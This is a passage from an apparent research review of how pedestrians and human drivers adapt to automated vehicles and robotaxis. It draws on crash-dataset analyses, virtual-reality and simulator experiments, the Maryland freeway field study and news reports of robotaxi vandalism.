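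*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It uses Argoverse 2, which contains 250,000 clips of 11 seconds each from six American cities. Here too the "AV" is the car that made the recording, which pedestrians could recognise by the sensors on its roof, and every other vehicle counts as human-driven. The team looked for risky encounters, in which the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide within five seconds and stayed so for at least a second. They found 411 such encounters with the recording car and 2,404 with other vehicles.

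Pedestrians moved at an average of 1.08 metres per second near the recording car, compared with 1.28 near other vehicles. At those speeds, crossing a ten-metre road would take 9.3 seconds near the recording car and 7.8 near other vehicles. Pedestrians also reacted to the recording car sooner, mostly within 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, and this difference was statistically significant. Pu and colleagues estimated reaction time by finding the delay at which the pedestrian's changes of speed best matched the vehicle's, which is only a rough guide to when the pedestrian noticed the car.

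Pedestrians may walk slowly because they are nervous and want to see what the car will do, or because they are confident it will wait. The quick reactions fit nervousness better, since people who took the car's caution for granted would have less reason to watch it closely.

The recording car may also have driven differently from the others, and people may have been responding to that. To separate differences in driving from differences in pedestrian behaviour, Pu and colleagues trained one simulated pedestrian on encounters with the recording car and another on encounters with ordinary vehicles, then swapped the two pedestrians.

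| Encounters with | Real pedestrians' average speed | Speed of the simulated pedestrian trained on the other kind of vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The recording car | 1.08 m/s | 2.17 m/s |
| Other vehicles | 1.28 m/s | 1.20 m/s |

The simulated pedestrian that had learned from the recording car stayed slower than real people near ordinary vehicles, which suggests that people respond to the car itself as well as to how it moves. But the gap is only about 6% (the paper's text gives 14.7%, which doesn't match the averages in its table). The other swap produced a pedestrian that jogged in front of the recording car at twice the speed of real people. That model was probably used in situations unlike those it learned from, so neither swap is strong evidence. The paper's abstract also reports fewer conflicts and more yielding by pedestrians around AVs, but those figures come from model-generated encounters.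 The difference in real walking speeds, 1.08 against 1.28, is more reliable.

Some of this caution may come from how smoothly the software drives. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) describes 23 cases in which a pedestrian hesitated while a vehicle turned left, 14 with human drivers and nine with AVs. AVs made up a small share of the traffic in those recordings, so hesitation was probably more common around them, but the rates can't be calculated without the total number of encounters. In several cases the pedestrian began to slow as the AV entered the intersection and kept slowing, although the car did nothing sudden. Human drivers often slowed earlier, near the stop line, and pedestrians may have taken this as an offer to let them cross. The AV held a steady speed, so pedestrians had less indication of whether it would yield.

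### Virtual streets, surveys and runners

*Wait or cross* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to convoys of automated trucks, summarises an online survey of 493 people in Australia from 2022. Respondents said they would be more likely to make a risky crossing in front of an AV than in front of a human-driven car, and they thought doing so was less dangerous. But in a virtual-reality experiment in France by Dommes and colleagues (2021), which the same paper covers, 30 younger and 30 older adults hesitated in front of AVs, setting off later and taking longer to cross.

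People who think about AVs in general may remember mainly that AVs are designed to stop. But when they see one coming, even in virtual reality, they have to decide whether it has noticed them. If this explanation is right, surveys measure an intention to cross in front of AVs that many people abandon at the kerb. They could still act on it later, once they have seen enough AVs stop.

Dommes and colleagues also found an exception that matters for safety. On a two-way street, participants accepted shorter gaps when an AV gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars approached in the far lane. The AV's caution led them to cross in front of drivers who had given no sign of stopping. Pedestrians may feel obliged to cross once the AV has stopped for them, or may take its stopping as a sign that the whole road is clear, so they are not necessarily exploiting it.

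Studying runners is one way to test what the crossing game predicts about people in a hurry, because stopping is a greater burden for them. In *Running into Traffic* (Al-Taie, Goodge and colleagues, 2026), 24 people with some running experience crossed a virtual street while moving around a real open space in Britain. A headset showed them the buildings, the road and a life-size driverless Citroën approaching at 48 km/h. The car yielded in half of the trials, and it either announced its intentions with one of two light displays or had no display. Each person crossed six times walking and six times running.

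In the same number of trials, people stopped 163 times while walking and 63 times while running. Runners also felt less safe, averaging 3.26 out of 5 against 3.88 for walkers, and judged their own decisions riskier (2.67 against 2.15). Walking or running accounted for about 9% of the variation in feelings of safety and 6% in judgements of risk, which are moderate effects. The virtual car hit three people, all of whom were running, and in each case it had not yielded.

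Al-Taie said in the University of Glasgow's *Self-driving cars may need to adapt to share roads safely with runners* (2026) that slowing for a car and then speeding up again "takes a real physical effort". This fits the game, but it isn't evidence that people exploit a cautious car. Two of the three runners who were hit knew from the lights that the car would not stop and tried to cross ahead of it, as they might have done with a human driver. The study included no human-driven car for comparison.

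### Blocking machines without saving time

Many encounters don't involve crossing a road. A child who stands in front of a robot, or a man who parks his car in front of a robotaxi, isn't saving any time, so the crossing game can't explain their motive. It does explain how they can do it, since a machine that stops for everybody also stops for people who want to obstruct it or annoy its owner.

Children who mistreat robots do so largely out of curiosity. Researchers placed a social robot, one built to interact with people, in a shopping-mall hallway and saw children insult it, repeatedly block its path and sometimes kick and punch it. Over 13 days they interviewed 23 children whose abuse had been serious. Most had wanted to see how the robot would react, or had enjoyed what they were doing. Because the children were chosen for their misbehaviour, the interviews are evidence of motives but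 not of how many children mistreat robots.

For a curious child, a robot that reacts to being blocked is more interesting than one that doesn't. Attempts to stop children from abusing robots are consistent with this. Robots that pleaded for sympathy or used polite or emotional words had little success. Running away or hiding reduced the abuse, but a robot can't do its job while it hides. One team built a robot that pulled its head and limbs into a shell for a while when children abused it. When the pause was the right length, the children abused it less and still wanted to play with it.

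Passers-by have also kicked delivery robots on pavements. The reports of this are mostly anecdotes, with no count of how many people walked past and left the robot alone.

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco calling themselves Safe Street Rebel protested against robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars were run by Waymo and Cruise, a company then owned by General Motors, and state regulators were deciding whether to let both expand their services. A cone kept a car where it was until somebody removed it. Firmer driving at crossings would not have stopped the activists, because they were exploiting the cars' caution for publicity, not to cross the road sooner as impatient pedestrians do.

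Other people seem simply hostile. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Denver police blame one man for about 30 attacks since Waymo's service opened there in September 2026. They say he has blocked the cars with his Toyota and traffic cones and thrown eggs at them, sometimes without leaving his seat. A spokesperson for the district attorney said the office didn't believe a crime had occurred because there was no damage, although officials are still investigating. Waymo says it has had to take cars off the road and pay up to $2,000 to clean them. Nobody has reported why the man does it.

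Attacks on occupied cars are more serious. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a late-night attack in San Francisco in May 2026, in which two people shattered the windscreen of a stationary Waymo with a passenger in the front seat. For about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. A human driver might have driven away or at least sounded the horn. In experiments with money, people treated machines better when a person stood to gain or lose, but a visible passenger did not protect this car.

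Counts of such attacks can mislead because one person may commit many of them. One man accounts for the 30 or so in Denver, and in San Francisco, prosecutors charged a single suspect in 2025 over four incidents. A few repeat attackers can therefore generate frequent alarming news in cities where almost everybody leaves the cars alone. Known attacks are rare for the distance covered, as Waymo's fleet has driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and adds about 4 million a week, but nobody knows how many minor acts go unreported.

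Ordinary self-interest is probably the most common of these motives, since it requires neither a grievance nor much nerve. The best figure for it is still from interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues, in which ten of 52 residents described taking advantage of AVs, though the interviewees included drivers and cyclists as well as pedestrians.

### Will people stop waiting?

Miller's *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, forecasts that more people will exploit robotaxis as they learn how safe it is. Like Millard-Ball, Miller argues that robotaxis remove the danger that makes people wait. He expects pedestrians to copy others who cross against the signal, cyclists to stop checking before they merge, and delivery drivers to double-park in front of robotaxis because nobody will argue. He predicts that traffic will eventually seize up. He sees little hope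 in fines or fences and would rather make this behaviour shameful, as smoking in restaurants became.

Miller adds to Millard-Ball's argument the claim that the habit will spread from person to person, but his evidence is thin. The essay opens with an imagined scene in which a man in Phoenix crosses against the signal while a Waymo waits for him. The rest relies mainly on video clips and unspecified "edge cases". The clips prove that some people behave this way, but they can't show whether the number is growing, because people film pedestrians who cross against the signal and not the many who wait.

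Robotaxis do not always yield to pedestrians. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a report by Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post*, who recorded more than a dozen Waymos in one week failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. He would step onto the stripes, look at the car and wait, and it would drive past. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross.

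Suppose each of those cars had failed to stop in the game's sense, meaning it would have hit Fowler if he had kept walking. If a collision is a thousand times as bad as a quick crossing is good, stepping out would have been worthwhile only if he had met more than 12,000 Waymos that week. The cars were probably safer than that, because a car that passes a man who has paused may still brake for one who keeps walking. But a pedestrian at the kerb can't tell whether a car that isn't stopping would brake if he stepped out.

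Waymo's explanation suggests a different incentive from the one in Miller's essay. If the software yields to people who look as though they will cross, it will yield to a pedestrian who strides out without looking, but may treat one who steps out and waits politely as letting the car go first. People who use a crosswalk regularly could learn to be bolder because the cars do not always yield, which is riskier than being bold in front of cars that do.

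Fowler's count comes from one man at one crossing and lacks a figure for the cars that did stop. Waymo has since changed its software, and not every change has made the cars more cautious. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes more assertive driving, such as crossing a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox* (2026) reports that Waymos in Austin and Atlanta illegally passed stopped school buses and continued to do so after a software update meant to prevent it. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems It Creates New Ones* (2026) cites a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

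Even so, the cars are no more dangerous to walk near than cars driven by people. In Waymo's own study of 56.7 million miles, summarised in GrowSF's *Waymo robotaxis are safer than human drivers* (2025), its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. That figure doesn't show how pedestrians behave, because a car that brakes well prevents the injury whether the person stepped out carefully or carelessly. If people did become bolder in front of such cars, the first sign would be more delays for the cars.

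San Francisco has had delays without people bullying robotaxis. On 4 July 2026, Waymos struggled with growing crowds and traffic, and by the end of the fireworks they had stopped in travel lanes and blocked important streets, according to a letter from the city's mayor that Barmann quotes. The robotaxis' share of the blame is uncertain, because the roads were already congested and Uber, which also blamed Waymo, competes with it for passengers. But a large enough crowd in the road can stop a cautious car without anyone trying to exploit it. The gridlock Miller forecasts could therefore occur on crowded evenings even if most people still wait at the kerb on ordinary days.

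So far, the evidence from ordinary days goes against Miller's forecast. People near a car with sensors on its roof walk more slowly, react sooner and sometimes hesitate when they could go. However, much of that evidence comes from people who had probably met few such cars, and Miller's forecast is about what they will do after hundreds of encounters. The only result here about learning is consistent with his forecast, since Chang's volunteers gained trust within 20 minutes. The drone footage from that experiment could show whether they also learned to take advantage of the robotaxis. If so, they would have accepted shorter gaps in front of the robotaxis on their last crossings than on their first, while the gaps they accepted in front of ordinary cars stayed the same.

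## Human drivers around automated vehicles

The crossing game predicts that drivers will take advantage of a cautious car sooner than pedestrians will, because drivers have less to lose and so need less certainty that it will yield. If a driver pulls out in front of an AV at town speeds and it fails to brake, the usual result is damaged bodywork, while a pedestrian who makes the same mistake may die. In some experiments, drivers moved in closer ahead of a car they believed was automated. On American freeways, however, researchers found no clear rise in such behaviour around a car marked "self-driving".

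### Merging

A driver waiting at a side road watches the gaps between cars on the main road and pulls out when one is long enough. Traffic engineers call this *gap acceptance* and measure gaps in seconds. The smallest gap a driver will accept is the *critical gap*. The critical gap is hard to observe, because someone who takes a seven-second gap might also have taken a six-second one. Researchers estimate it from the gaps drivers accept and refuse, or ask drivers to indicate it.

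In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) ran a Wizard-of-Oz test on a quiet, straight road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands, with 18 men who brought their own cars. A professional driver approached each waiting participant in a Toyota Prius at 40 km/h. On some runs the Prius looked ordinary, and on others it had a fake lidar on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel so that his hands were less visible. For safety, the participant did not pull out in front of it, but lowered his hand at the last moment he would still have done so.

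Critical gaps were significantly shorter when the Prius was presented as an AV. The same man drove it at the same speeds in both conditions, so the difference probably came from what participants believed about the car. After three runs with the AV, most participants read a short text about it. Nine read that it avoided risks, fully detected its surroundings and accurately predicted what others would do. Eight read that it sometimes failed to detect things, which could lead to unsafe situations. The favourable text shortened critical gaps further, while the unfavourable one made no significant difference. Participants said they felt safe anyway because a driver in the car could take over.

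The texts always came before the last AV runs, so familiarity could also have made the men bolder. But those who read the unfavourable text had just as much practice, and their gaps did not shrink significantly. A bigger worry is that lowering a hand carries no risk. The participants were all men, most worked in science or technology, and they had seen pictures showing how to tell the two versions of the Prius apart.

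*Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (Reddy, 2025) includes the Dutch test, followed by an experiment in which people had to pull out at junctions, though only in a simulator. The results cover 95 drivers, who each drove along a motorway and a regional road before reaching three T-junctions with stop signs. They saw message boards on the way indicating that they were running late. In every scenario with AVs, half of the other vehicles were automated. Reddy varied whether the AVs looked different from other cars and how they drove. Defensive AVs kept 3.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and less defensive ones 1.5 seconds. Even the less defensive AVs were more careful than the simulated human drivers, who kept between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds and sometimes broke the speed limit.

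At the junctions, gaps in the main-road traffic varied randomly from three to ten seconds, regardless of the AVs' usual driving style. That style could therefore influence a driver's choice there only through what the driver had seen earlier in the drive.

Neither the AVs' appearance nor their driving style had a significant effect on accepted gaps by itself, but the combination did. Adding up the estimates in Reddy's statistical model gives these averages:

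| The driver pulled out in front of | After driving among less defensive AVs | After driving among defensive AVs |
|---|---|---|
| A recognisable AV | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |
| A car in traffic where AVs looked like other cars | 7.1 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Drivers who could recognise the AVs seem to have remembered how the AVs behaved. They wanted more room in front of AVs that had driven close to other cars, and less in front of AVs that had kept their distance. Estimated critical gaps followed the same pattern, with the shortest average, 6.15 seconds, in front of recognisable defensive AVs. In about ten minutes, these drivers apparently estimated how likely AVs were to yield and acted on that estimate.

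Drivers who couldn't tell which cars were automated seem to have imitated the traffic around them. Their critical gaps were shorter after driving among less defensive AVs than among defensive ones. However, the gaps they accepted were almost the same in the table (7.1 against 7.2 seconds), so the evidence of imitation depends on the method for estimating critical gaps.

### How small changes in gaps lengthen queues

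Changes of under a second matter because waiting time rises faster than the critical gap. Suppose cars on the main road arrive at random at a rate of q per second, and a driver needs a gap of t seconds. The average wait for one is

(e^(qt) − 1)/q − t.

With 600 cars an hour, q is one sixth. A driver who needs a six-second gap then waits 4.3 seconds on average, and one who needs a seven-second gap waits 6.3 seconds, almost 50% longer. Everyone queuing behind also waits, so the delay on a busy side road grows even more.

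Reddy built the simulator results into a microsimulation, a computer model of traffic that simulates each vehicle separately. He compared runs in which drivers adapted to AVs with runs in which they drove as they would in ordinary traffic. When 75% of vehicles were less defensive AVs, ignoring adaptation understated the delay to side-road drivers by about 75%, according to the dissertation's English summary.

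The Dutch summary instead describes the result as an increase of up to 75% once the model includes adaptation, which is a smaller effect than an understatement of 75%. If a model without adaptation predicts a wait of 20 seconds, a 75% increase makes it 35 seconds, while a 75% understatement would mean a true wait of 80 seconds. The smaller figure is safer to rely on. Either way, a city that plans junctions with a model of today's drivers could badly misjudge the queues.

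Drivers' adaptation to automated vehicles (AVs) does not necessarily lengthen queues. In Reddy's simulation, the longest queues formed when 75% of vehicles were defensive AVs and drivers did not adapt. This may be because drivers who adapt take shorter gaps in front of defensive AVs. Those shorter gaps could reduce safety, which Reddy did not analyse.

### Overtaking

In each run, the Prius slowed from 60 to 40 km/h, which prompted the participant to overtake. The Dutch researchers measured, in seconds, the gap the participant left in front of the Prius when pulling back in. This gap shows how much a driver relies on the overtaken vehicle to cope.

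The men pulled in closer when the Prius posed as an AV. In the runs after the favourable text they left an average gap of 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds before any text, or about 14 metres instead of 19 at 40 km/h. Those who followed the car for a while before overtaking also pulled in closer from one AV run to the next, while those who overtook without adjusting their speed showed no such trend.

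The rest of the manoeuvre did not change significantly. Overtaking time, distance to the side and relative speed were about the same as when the Prius looked ordinary. Soni and colleagues point out that pulling out and pulling back in both put participants in front of the AV, where they expect it to keep a safe distance. When they are alongside or behind, they have to keep the distance themselves. This is probably the most useful idea in the study, because it suggests that people can take advantage of AVs only when the AV has to give way.

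### Following

Researchers measure how closely one car follows another by *time headway*, the time between the two vehicles passing the same point. Some use the slightly shorter *time gap*, the time between the rear of the leading car and the front of the follower passing that point. An AV can't yield to somebody behind it, so a driver gains little by following one closely. Drivers may still move closer if they trust the AV to drive smoothly, or drop back if they fear that it will brake for no visible reason.

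In the Dutch test, half of the participants kept longer headways behind the supposed AV and half kept shorter ones. These changes seem to have cancelled out, leaving no significant difference overall. The researchers could also have missed a small effect, because the GPS sensors were accurate only to about four metres, or a quarter of a second at 60 km/h. A field experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2020), which Reddy cites, suggests that averages like this can hide real changes. Among its ten drivers, those who believed in AVs followed a recognisable one more closely, and sceptics stayed further back. When drivers couldn't tell it was an AV, they followed it as they would any car.

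Recordings of real traffic suggest that people follow AVs slightly more closely than they follow human drivers. Reddy also cites Wen and colleagues (2022), who found in Waymo's public data that drivers kept an average headway of 2.23 seconds behind an AV and 2.38 seconds behind a human driver. The difference may be partly due to where and how fast the AVs drive.

Reddy's own car-following experiment put 47 people in a simulator behind a car that looked either automated or ordinary. The analysis fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each drive. This formula predicts a driver's acceleration and braking from the driver's speed, the distance to the car ahead and how fast that distance is closing. Two of its settings describe how closely a person wants to follow. They are the time gap while moving and the *jam spacing*, which is the distance left to the car ahead when traffic stops.

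Behind a car that looked automated, jam spacing was about 1.3 to 1.6 metres shorter, depending on the version of the model. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) also reports that people wanted a shorter time gap behind AVs. But in the dissertation's regressions, which allow for differences between drivers, appearance changed the desired time gap by at most a tenth of a second, and the effect was far from significant. The jam spacing result is also doubtful, because the typical estimate was around 13 metres, far more than people leave in a real queue. This suggests that the model had trouble separating jam spacing from time gap.

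Another simulator study shows how easily a change in traffic can be mistaken for a change in behaviour. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 63 people drove on a motorway where automated trucks made up between 20% and 80% of the other vehicles. As the share of automated trucks rose, the proportion of time people spent following with a gap under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%, which could look like greater caution.

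Drivers did not change how they followed cars or trucks as the share of trucks rose. They always kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and the average gap grew because the time they spent behind trucks rose from 8% of their following time at the lowest share of trucks to 48% at the highest. The longer gaps did not reduce the rate of near-collisions with the vehicle ahead. Most of these happened near the ramps, when a driver closed quickly on a slower vehicle.

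All of the trucks in this experiment were automated, so it can't separate the effect of automation from that of size. Studies on real roads have even found drivers following vans and trucks more closely than cars. Chen and colleagues suggest that their virtual-reality headset, which tends to make distances look shorter, may have contributed to the long gaps. But their main point holds whichever vehicles people follow more closely. Any study that compares average headways before and after AVs arrive has to check which types of vehicle are following which.

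### A car marked "self-driving" on Maryland freeways

The participants in these experiments knew they were being watched, but in a study for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, the other drivers on the road did not know they were taking part. For *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) drove a Cadillac around a loop of Maryland freeways in 2019, when probably very few local drivers had encountered an AV.

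The car either looked ordinary or had "self-driving" lettering, a roof pod and a lit rear sign showing "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". The team tested each of these three appearances with two driving styles, for six conditions of eight trips each. In the automated style, the driver used Super Cruise, Cadillac's hands-off driver assistance, kept to the speed limit and hid both hands. In the manual style, the driver kept both hands visible, let the speed vary and went up to 5 mph over the limit to match the traffic. The car was never fully self-driving, and the driver had to watch the road throughout.

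A researcher hidden behind tinted glass in the back seat noted what passing drivers did, while cameras and radar recorded the vehicles. The team counted drivers as tailgating if they stayed less than a second behind the Cadillac for at least 20 seconds, and as cutting in if they moved into its lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead of it.

| What other drivers did | Ordinary appearance | "Self-driving" markings |
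|---|---|---|
| Looked at the car for over two seconds while passing | 35 of 1,200 (3%) | 758 of 2,558 (30%) |
| Moved a lane further away while passing | 31 of 1,231 (2.5%) | 128 of 2,686 (4.8%) |
| Tailgated | 75 of 675 (11.1%) | 177 of 1,448 (12.2%) |
| Cut in | 51 of 431 (11.8%) | 117 of 869 (13.5%) |

Drivers also took longer to pass the marked car, around 5.5 to 6 seconds instead of 4.5, and people in 28 passing vehicles took pictures of it or seemed to. The staring is a safety problem because earlier research links looking away from the road for more than two seconds with a higher risk of crashing. The researcher in the back seat estimated the length of each glance by eye and knew which markings the car had, but any resulting error could hardly explain a tenfold difference.

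The differences in tailgating and cut-ins were not significant, but this doesn't rule out an effect, especially for cut-ins. A rough calculation from the counts gives a range from about two percentage points fewer cut-ins around the marked car to about five points more. Five points would be an increase of over 40%, which would matter on a busy freeway.

Following drivers tailgated less often when the sign read "Automation ON" (72 of 705, or 10.2%) than when it read "Automation OFF" (105 of 743, or 14.1%). The car looked almost identical in both conditions, so Jenness and colleagues argue that drivers were responding to the meaning of the sign as well as to the car's strange appearance.

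This is weak evidence that people leave more room behind a car they think is driving itself. The rate for the unmarked car, 11.1%, lies between the two, and a test across all six conditions found no significant differences in tailgating. The study also included about 30 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

### Why drivers cut in closer in one study and not in another

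The Dutch and American results could both be right despite seeming contradictory. One reason is that the drivers knew different amounts about the AVs. The men at Rozenburg had learned how to recognise the supposed AV and watched it approach repeatedly with little else on the road. Some had just read that it was very safe. Most drivers in Maryland had a few seconds to take in an unfamiliar car, and they couldn't tell from a "self-driving" label whether it would brake for them. In Reddy's junction experiment too, being able to recognise AVs affected the gaps people accepted only in combination with how the AVs had driven.

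Novelty probably explains much of the reaction in Maryland, since people might stare at any odd-looking car, pass it slowly or move over a lane. If so, these reactions should fade as AVs become common, and more drivers will then know enough about the cars to take advantage of them.

The type of road also matters. Someone waiting at a junction needs a gap, and a cautious AV can provide one. Drivers on the freeway had little reason to exploit the Cadillac. It usually drove in the right-hand lane at about the speed of traffic or slightly below it, so a driver who wanted to get ahead could pass on the left. Cutting in 0.6 seconds ahead of another car at freeway speed is dangerous whoever is driving and gains almost nothing.

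Finally, the studies measured different things. The Dutch researchers observed the same 18 men repeatedly, so they could detect modest shifts in each man's driving, such as the change from 1.7 to 1.3 seconds after overtaking. Both gaps are well above 0.6 seconds, so neither would have counted as a cut-in in Maryland. Jenness and colleagues observed thousands of strangers but counted only extreme behaviour. Drivers might therefore have moved in somewhat closer to the Cadillac without the study detecting it.

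The Dutch result may also be partly an artefact, because volunteers who see a fake lidar appear and disappear can guess what the researchers are studying. The Maryland study is better evidence for how strangers behave on a freeway when they first meet a marked car. Neither study helps much in predicting how drivers behave in a city full of robotaxis, where they have had plenty of time to learn.

### When more of the traffic is automated

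Researchers usually study growing numbers of AVs in simulators, where they can set the share of automated traffic. A recent example, *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (July 2026), reports an experiment with 36 drivers in which defensive AVs made up 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the traffic. The researchers recorded how often drivers turned left without yielding and how far they stayed from other vehicles when changing lanes.

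The results depended on driving style. As the share of AVs rose, aggressive drivers changed their decisions in both situations, which the researchers interpret as more aggressive behaviour that could harm safety. Moderate drivers did so only when changing lanes, and defensive drivers did not change significantly in either situation. If the same holds on real roads, a small group of drivers could account for most of the added risk while the average driver hardly changes. This might also explain why a study that pools all passing drivers finds little effect.

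In a Swedish simulator study, drivers' response to automated vehicles depended on the kind of road. Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022), in *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, had 18 people drive on a highway where the other vehicles were either all automated or all human-driven. The automated vehicles kept longer gaps and drove more slowly. When driving among them, participants lengthened their own time gap from 3.0 to 3.5 seconds on the main highway but shortened it from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds when joining from an on-ramp.

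On the main highway, participants drove more like the AVs around them. At the ramp they did the opposite, and Aramrattana and colleagues don't establish why. Some people left more room among AVs and others left less. The study had 18 participants, so the averages could easily differ in another group.

Imitation appears more clearly in an experiment by de Zwart and colleagues (2023), which Reddy summarises. Their simulated AVs looked like ordinary cars and kept short headways. People kept a median headway of 2.09 seconds when no vehicles were automated, 1.70 seconds when half were, and 1.35 seconds when all were. They could not have been exploiting the AVs, because they couldn't recognise them, so they were probably imitating the traffic around them. Their reaction times did not improve to match the shorter headways.

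Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, extracted 7,636 lane changes from Waymo's public recordings of real traffic. They sorted the vehicles changing lanes into a gentler group, which they called cooperative, and a defective group, based on features such as how long the manoeuvre took and how sharply the vehicle crossed the line. They did the same for the vehicles that ended up behind in the new lane. AVs were more likely than human drivers to fall into the cooperative group, both when changing lanes and when another vehicle moved in ahead.

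The team used the same recordings to estimate what each side gained or lost by cooperating. They looked for social dilemmas, where cooperation is better for traffic as a whole but leaves cooperative drivers open to exploitation. These were rare, occurring in about 4% of lane changes for the vehicle moving over and 11% for the vehicle behind. Most resembled the Stag Hunt or the Prisoner's Dilemma. Chicken, the game that best describes a pedestrian facing a car, hardly occurred.

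Chung and colleagues then simulated repeated encounters and found that cooperation grew over time whatever the share of AVs. This prediction goes against the idea that polite machines will teach people to be rude, but the model was estimated from encounters lasting a few seconds, with no data on how anyone behaved later. The team also notes inaccuracies in the dataset and presents the work more as a method than as a set of findings. The groups' names could also be misleading, since a slow, gentle lane change might show courtesy or only caution.

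### What lasts and what spreads to other drivers

Changes in how people drive around AVs will affect only the places where AVs are, unless people keep their new habits when no AV is nearby. In that case, AVs could change how people treat one another.

The standard example of imitation is a simulator study by Gouy and colleagues (2014), *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*. A platoon is a line of automated vehicles that follow one another very closely. Participants followed a car while a platoon drove in the next lane. According to Aramrattana and colleagues' summary, they kept significantly shorter headways beside a platoon whose vehicles were 0.3 seconds apart than beside one whose vehicles were 1.4 seconds apart, and spent more time less than a second behind the car ahead. Human drivers can't safely copy a platoon, because its vehicles react much faster than people do.

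Gouy and colleagues found that people kept shorter headways while driving beside a platoon. They reported no carry-over from one platoon condition to the next, so the effect appears to have ended with the encounter, though other researchers sometimes cite this work as evidence that it persists afterwards. Reddy's junction experiment gives slightly more reason to expect carry-over, since drivers there applied what they had seen on the motorway a few minutes earlier. But they applied it to the same kind of vehicle in the same drive, so they may have learned something about AVs without changing how they drive around everyone else.

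In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 150 pairs of people drive small robotic vehicles over the internet in a game where the two had to coordinate to get past each other. Some of the vehicles had automatic braking and others automatic steering. People gave way to each other more with automatic braking. With automatic steering, the pairs did not develop the give-and-take that otherwise emerged, and players pursued their own interests. They kept doing so after the researchers switched the steering assistance off, so it may have become a habit.

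One explanation is that braking assistance still leaves a person to decide whether to give way, while steering assistance guides the two vehicles past each other without either driver making that decision. Neither driver then has a favour to return, so the pair has no basis for reciprocity. Drivers who let the next car in because somebody let them in rely on the kind of unspoken agreement that Klein, Woods and colleagues describe among highway drivers, and people may need practice to maintain it.

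However, the people in this experiment were using the assistance themselves. Somebody who only shares the road with AVs still steers and has to negotiate with human drivers. The experiment shows that driving technology can weaken reciprocity between people, and that the effect can last at least briefly after the technology is gone, but it doesn't show that meeting robotaxis affects other drivers in the same way. To test that, researchers could have people drive among AVs that always give way, then put them in traffic with other people and count how often they let somebody in.

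There is almost no evidence about longer periods. The men at Rozenburg met the Prius ten times, and it was presented as an AV in only six of those runs. Reddy's junction experiment took each person 60 to 90 minutes, Chen's sessions lasted about 65 minutes, and a typical Maryland driver passed the Cadillac in a few seconds. Even within an hour, people can change their driving for reasons unrelated to AVs. In Chen's experiment, the average time gap shrank by 0.13 seconds with each drive, apparently because people were getting used to the simulator.

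None of these studies followed drivers for weeks. Waymo's recordings might help fill the gap if researchers compared how closely drivers merge in front of its cars in the same city several years apart. They would have to allow for changes in Waymo's driving, because people may be adapting to cars that have become more assertive.

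## Misreading what a machine is about to do

Drivers who cut in ahead of an AV because they expect it to brake are usually right, but other people are just as sure of what a machine will do and are wrong. For example, a pedestrian may step off the kerb because he assumes a stopped car is waiting for him, and then the car moves. Someone who misreads a machine has already acted on a false belief, unlike someone who is merely surprised by it, so he may be in the road when he discovers the mistake.

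### How drivers show what they intend

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) observed 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six sites in three European countries. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, they report that hardly anyone honked, flashed headlights or gestured. People mostly worked out who would go first from how the others moved. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Barry Brown, who studies traffic as a form of social interaction, says that driving slowly or quickly to show an intention is a fundamental driving skill. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), an essay first published by The Conversation, he writes that drivers combine such movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests.

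*Agreeing to Cross* (2017), a study of how drivers and pedestrians communicate, describes one such exchange. A woman starts to cross without looking, then checks the road, sees that the driver is yielding and keeps walking. Stepping out was in effect a request to cross, and the driver agreed to it by slowing down.

Pedestrians can rely on a human driver slowing down because people who brake in front of a pedestrian nearly always do it for the pedestrian. An automated vehicle may brake for another reason.

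| Movement | Usual reason when a person is driving | Another possible reason when software is driving |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing before a crossing | Letting the pedestrian go first | Caution or uncertainty about something else |
| Creeping forward at a junction | Claiming the next turn | Getting a better view past a parked van |
| Moving to the edge of the lane | Wanting to merge | Leaving more room for a cyclist on the other side |
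| Stopping in the road | Letting somebody pass | The software has met a situation it can't resolve |

Human drivers also creep forward for a better view and slow for things that nobody else has noticed, but they do so at different rates than machines. Somebody who has watched drivers for thirty years has a good sense of what these movements usually mean, and may misread a machine by assuming the same odds apply. Sometimes the machine displays its real reason where people outside can't see it. Tesla's driver-assistance software, for instance, shows a notice on a screen inside the car when it creeps forward for visibility.

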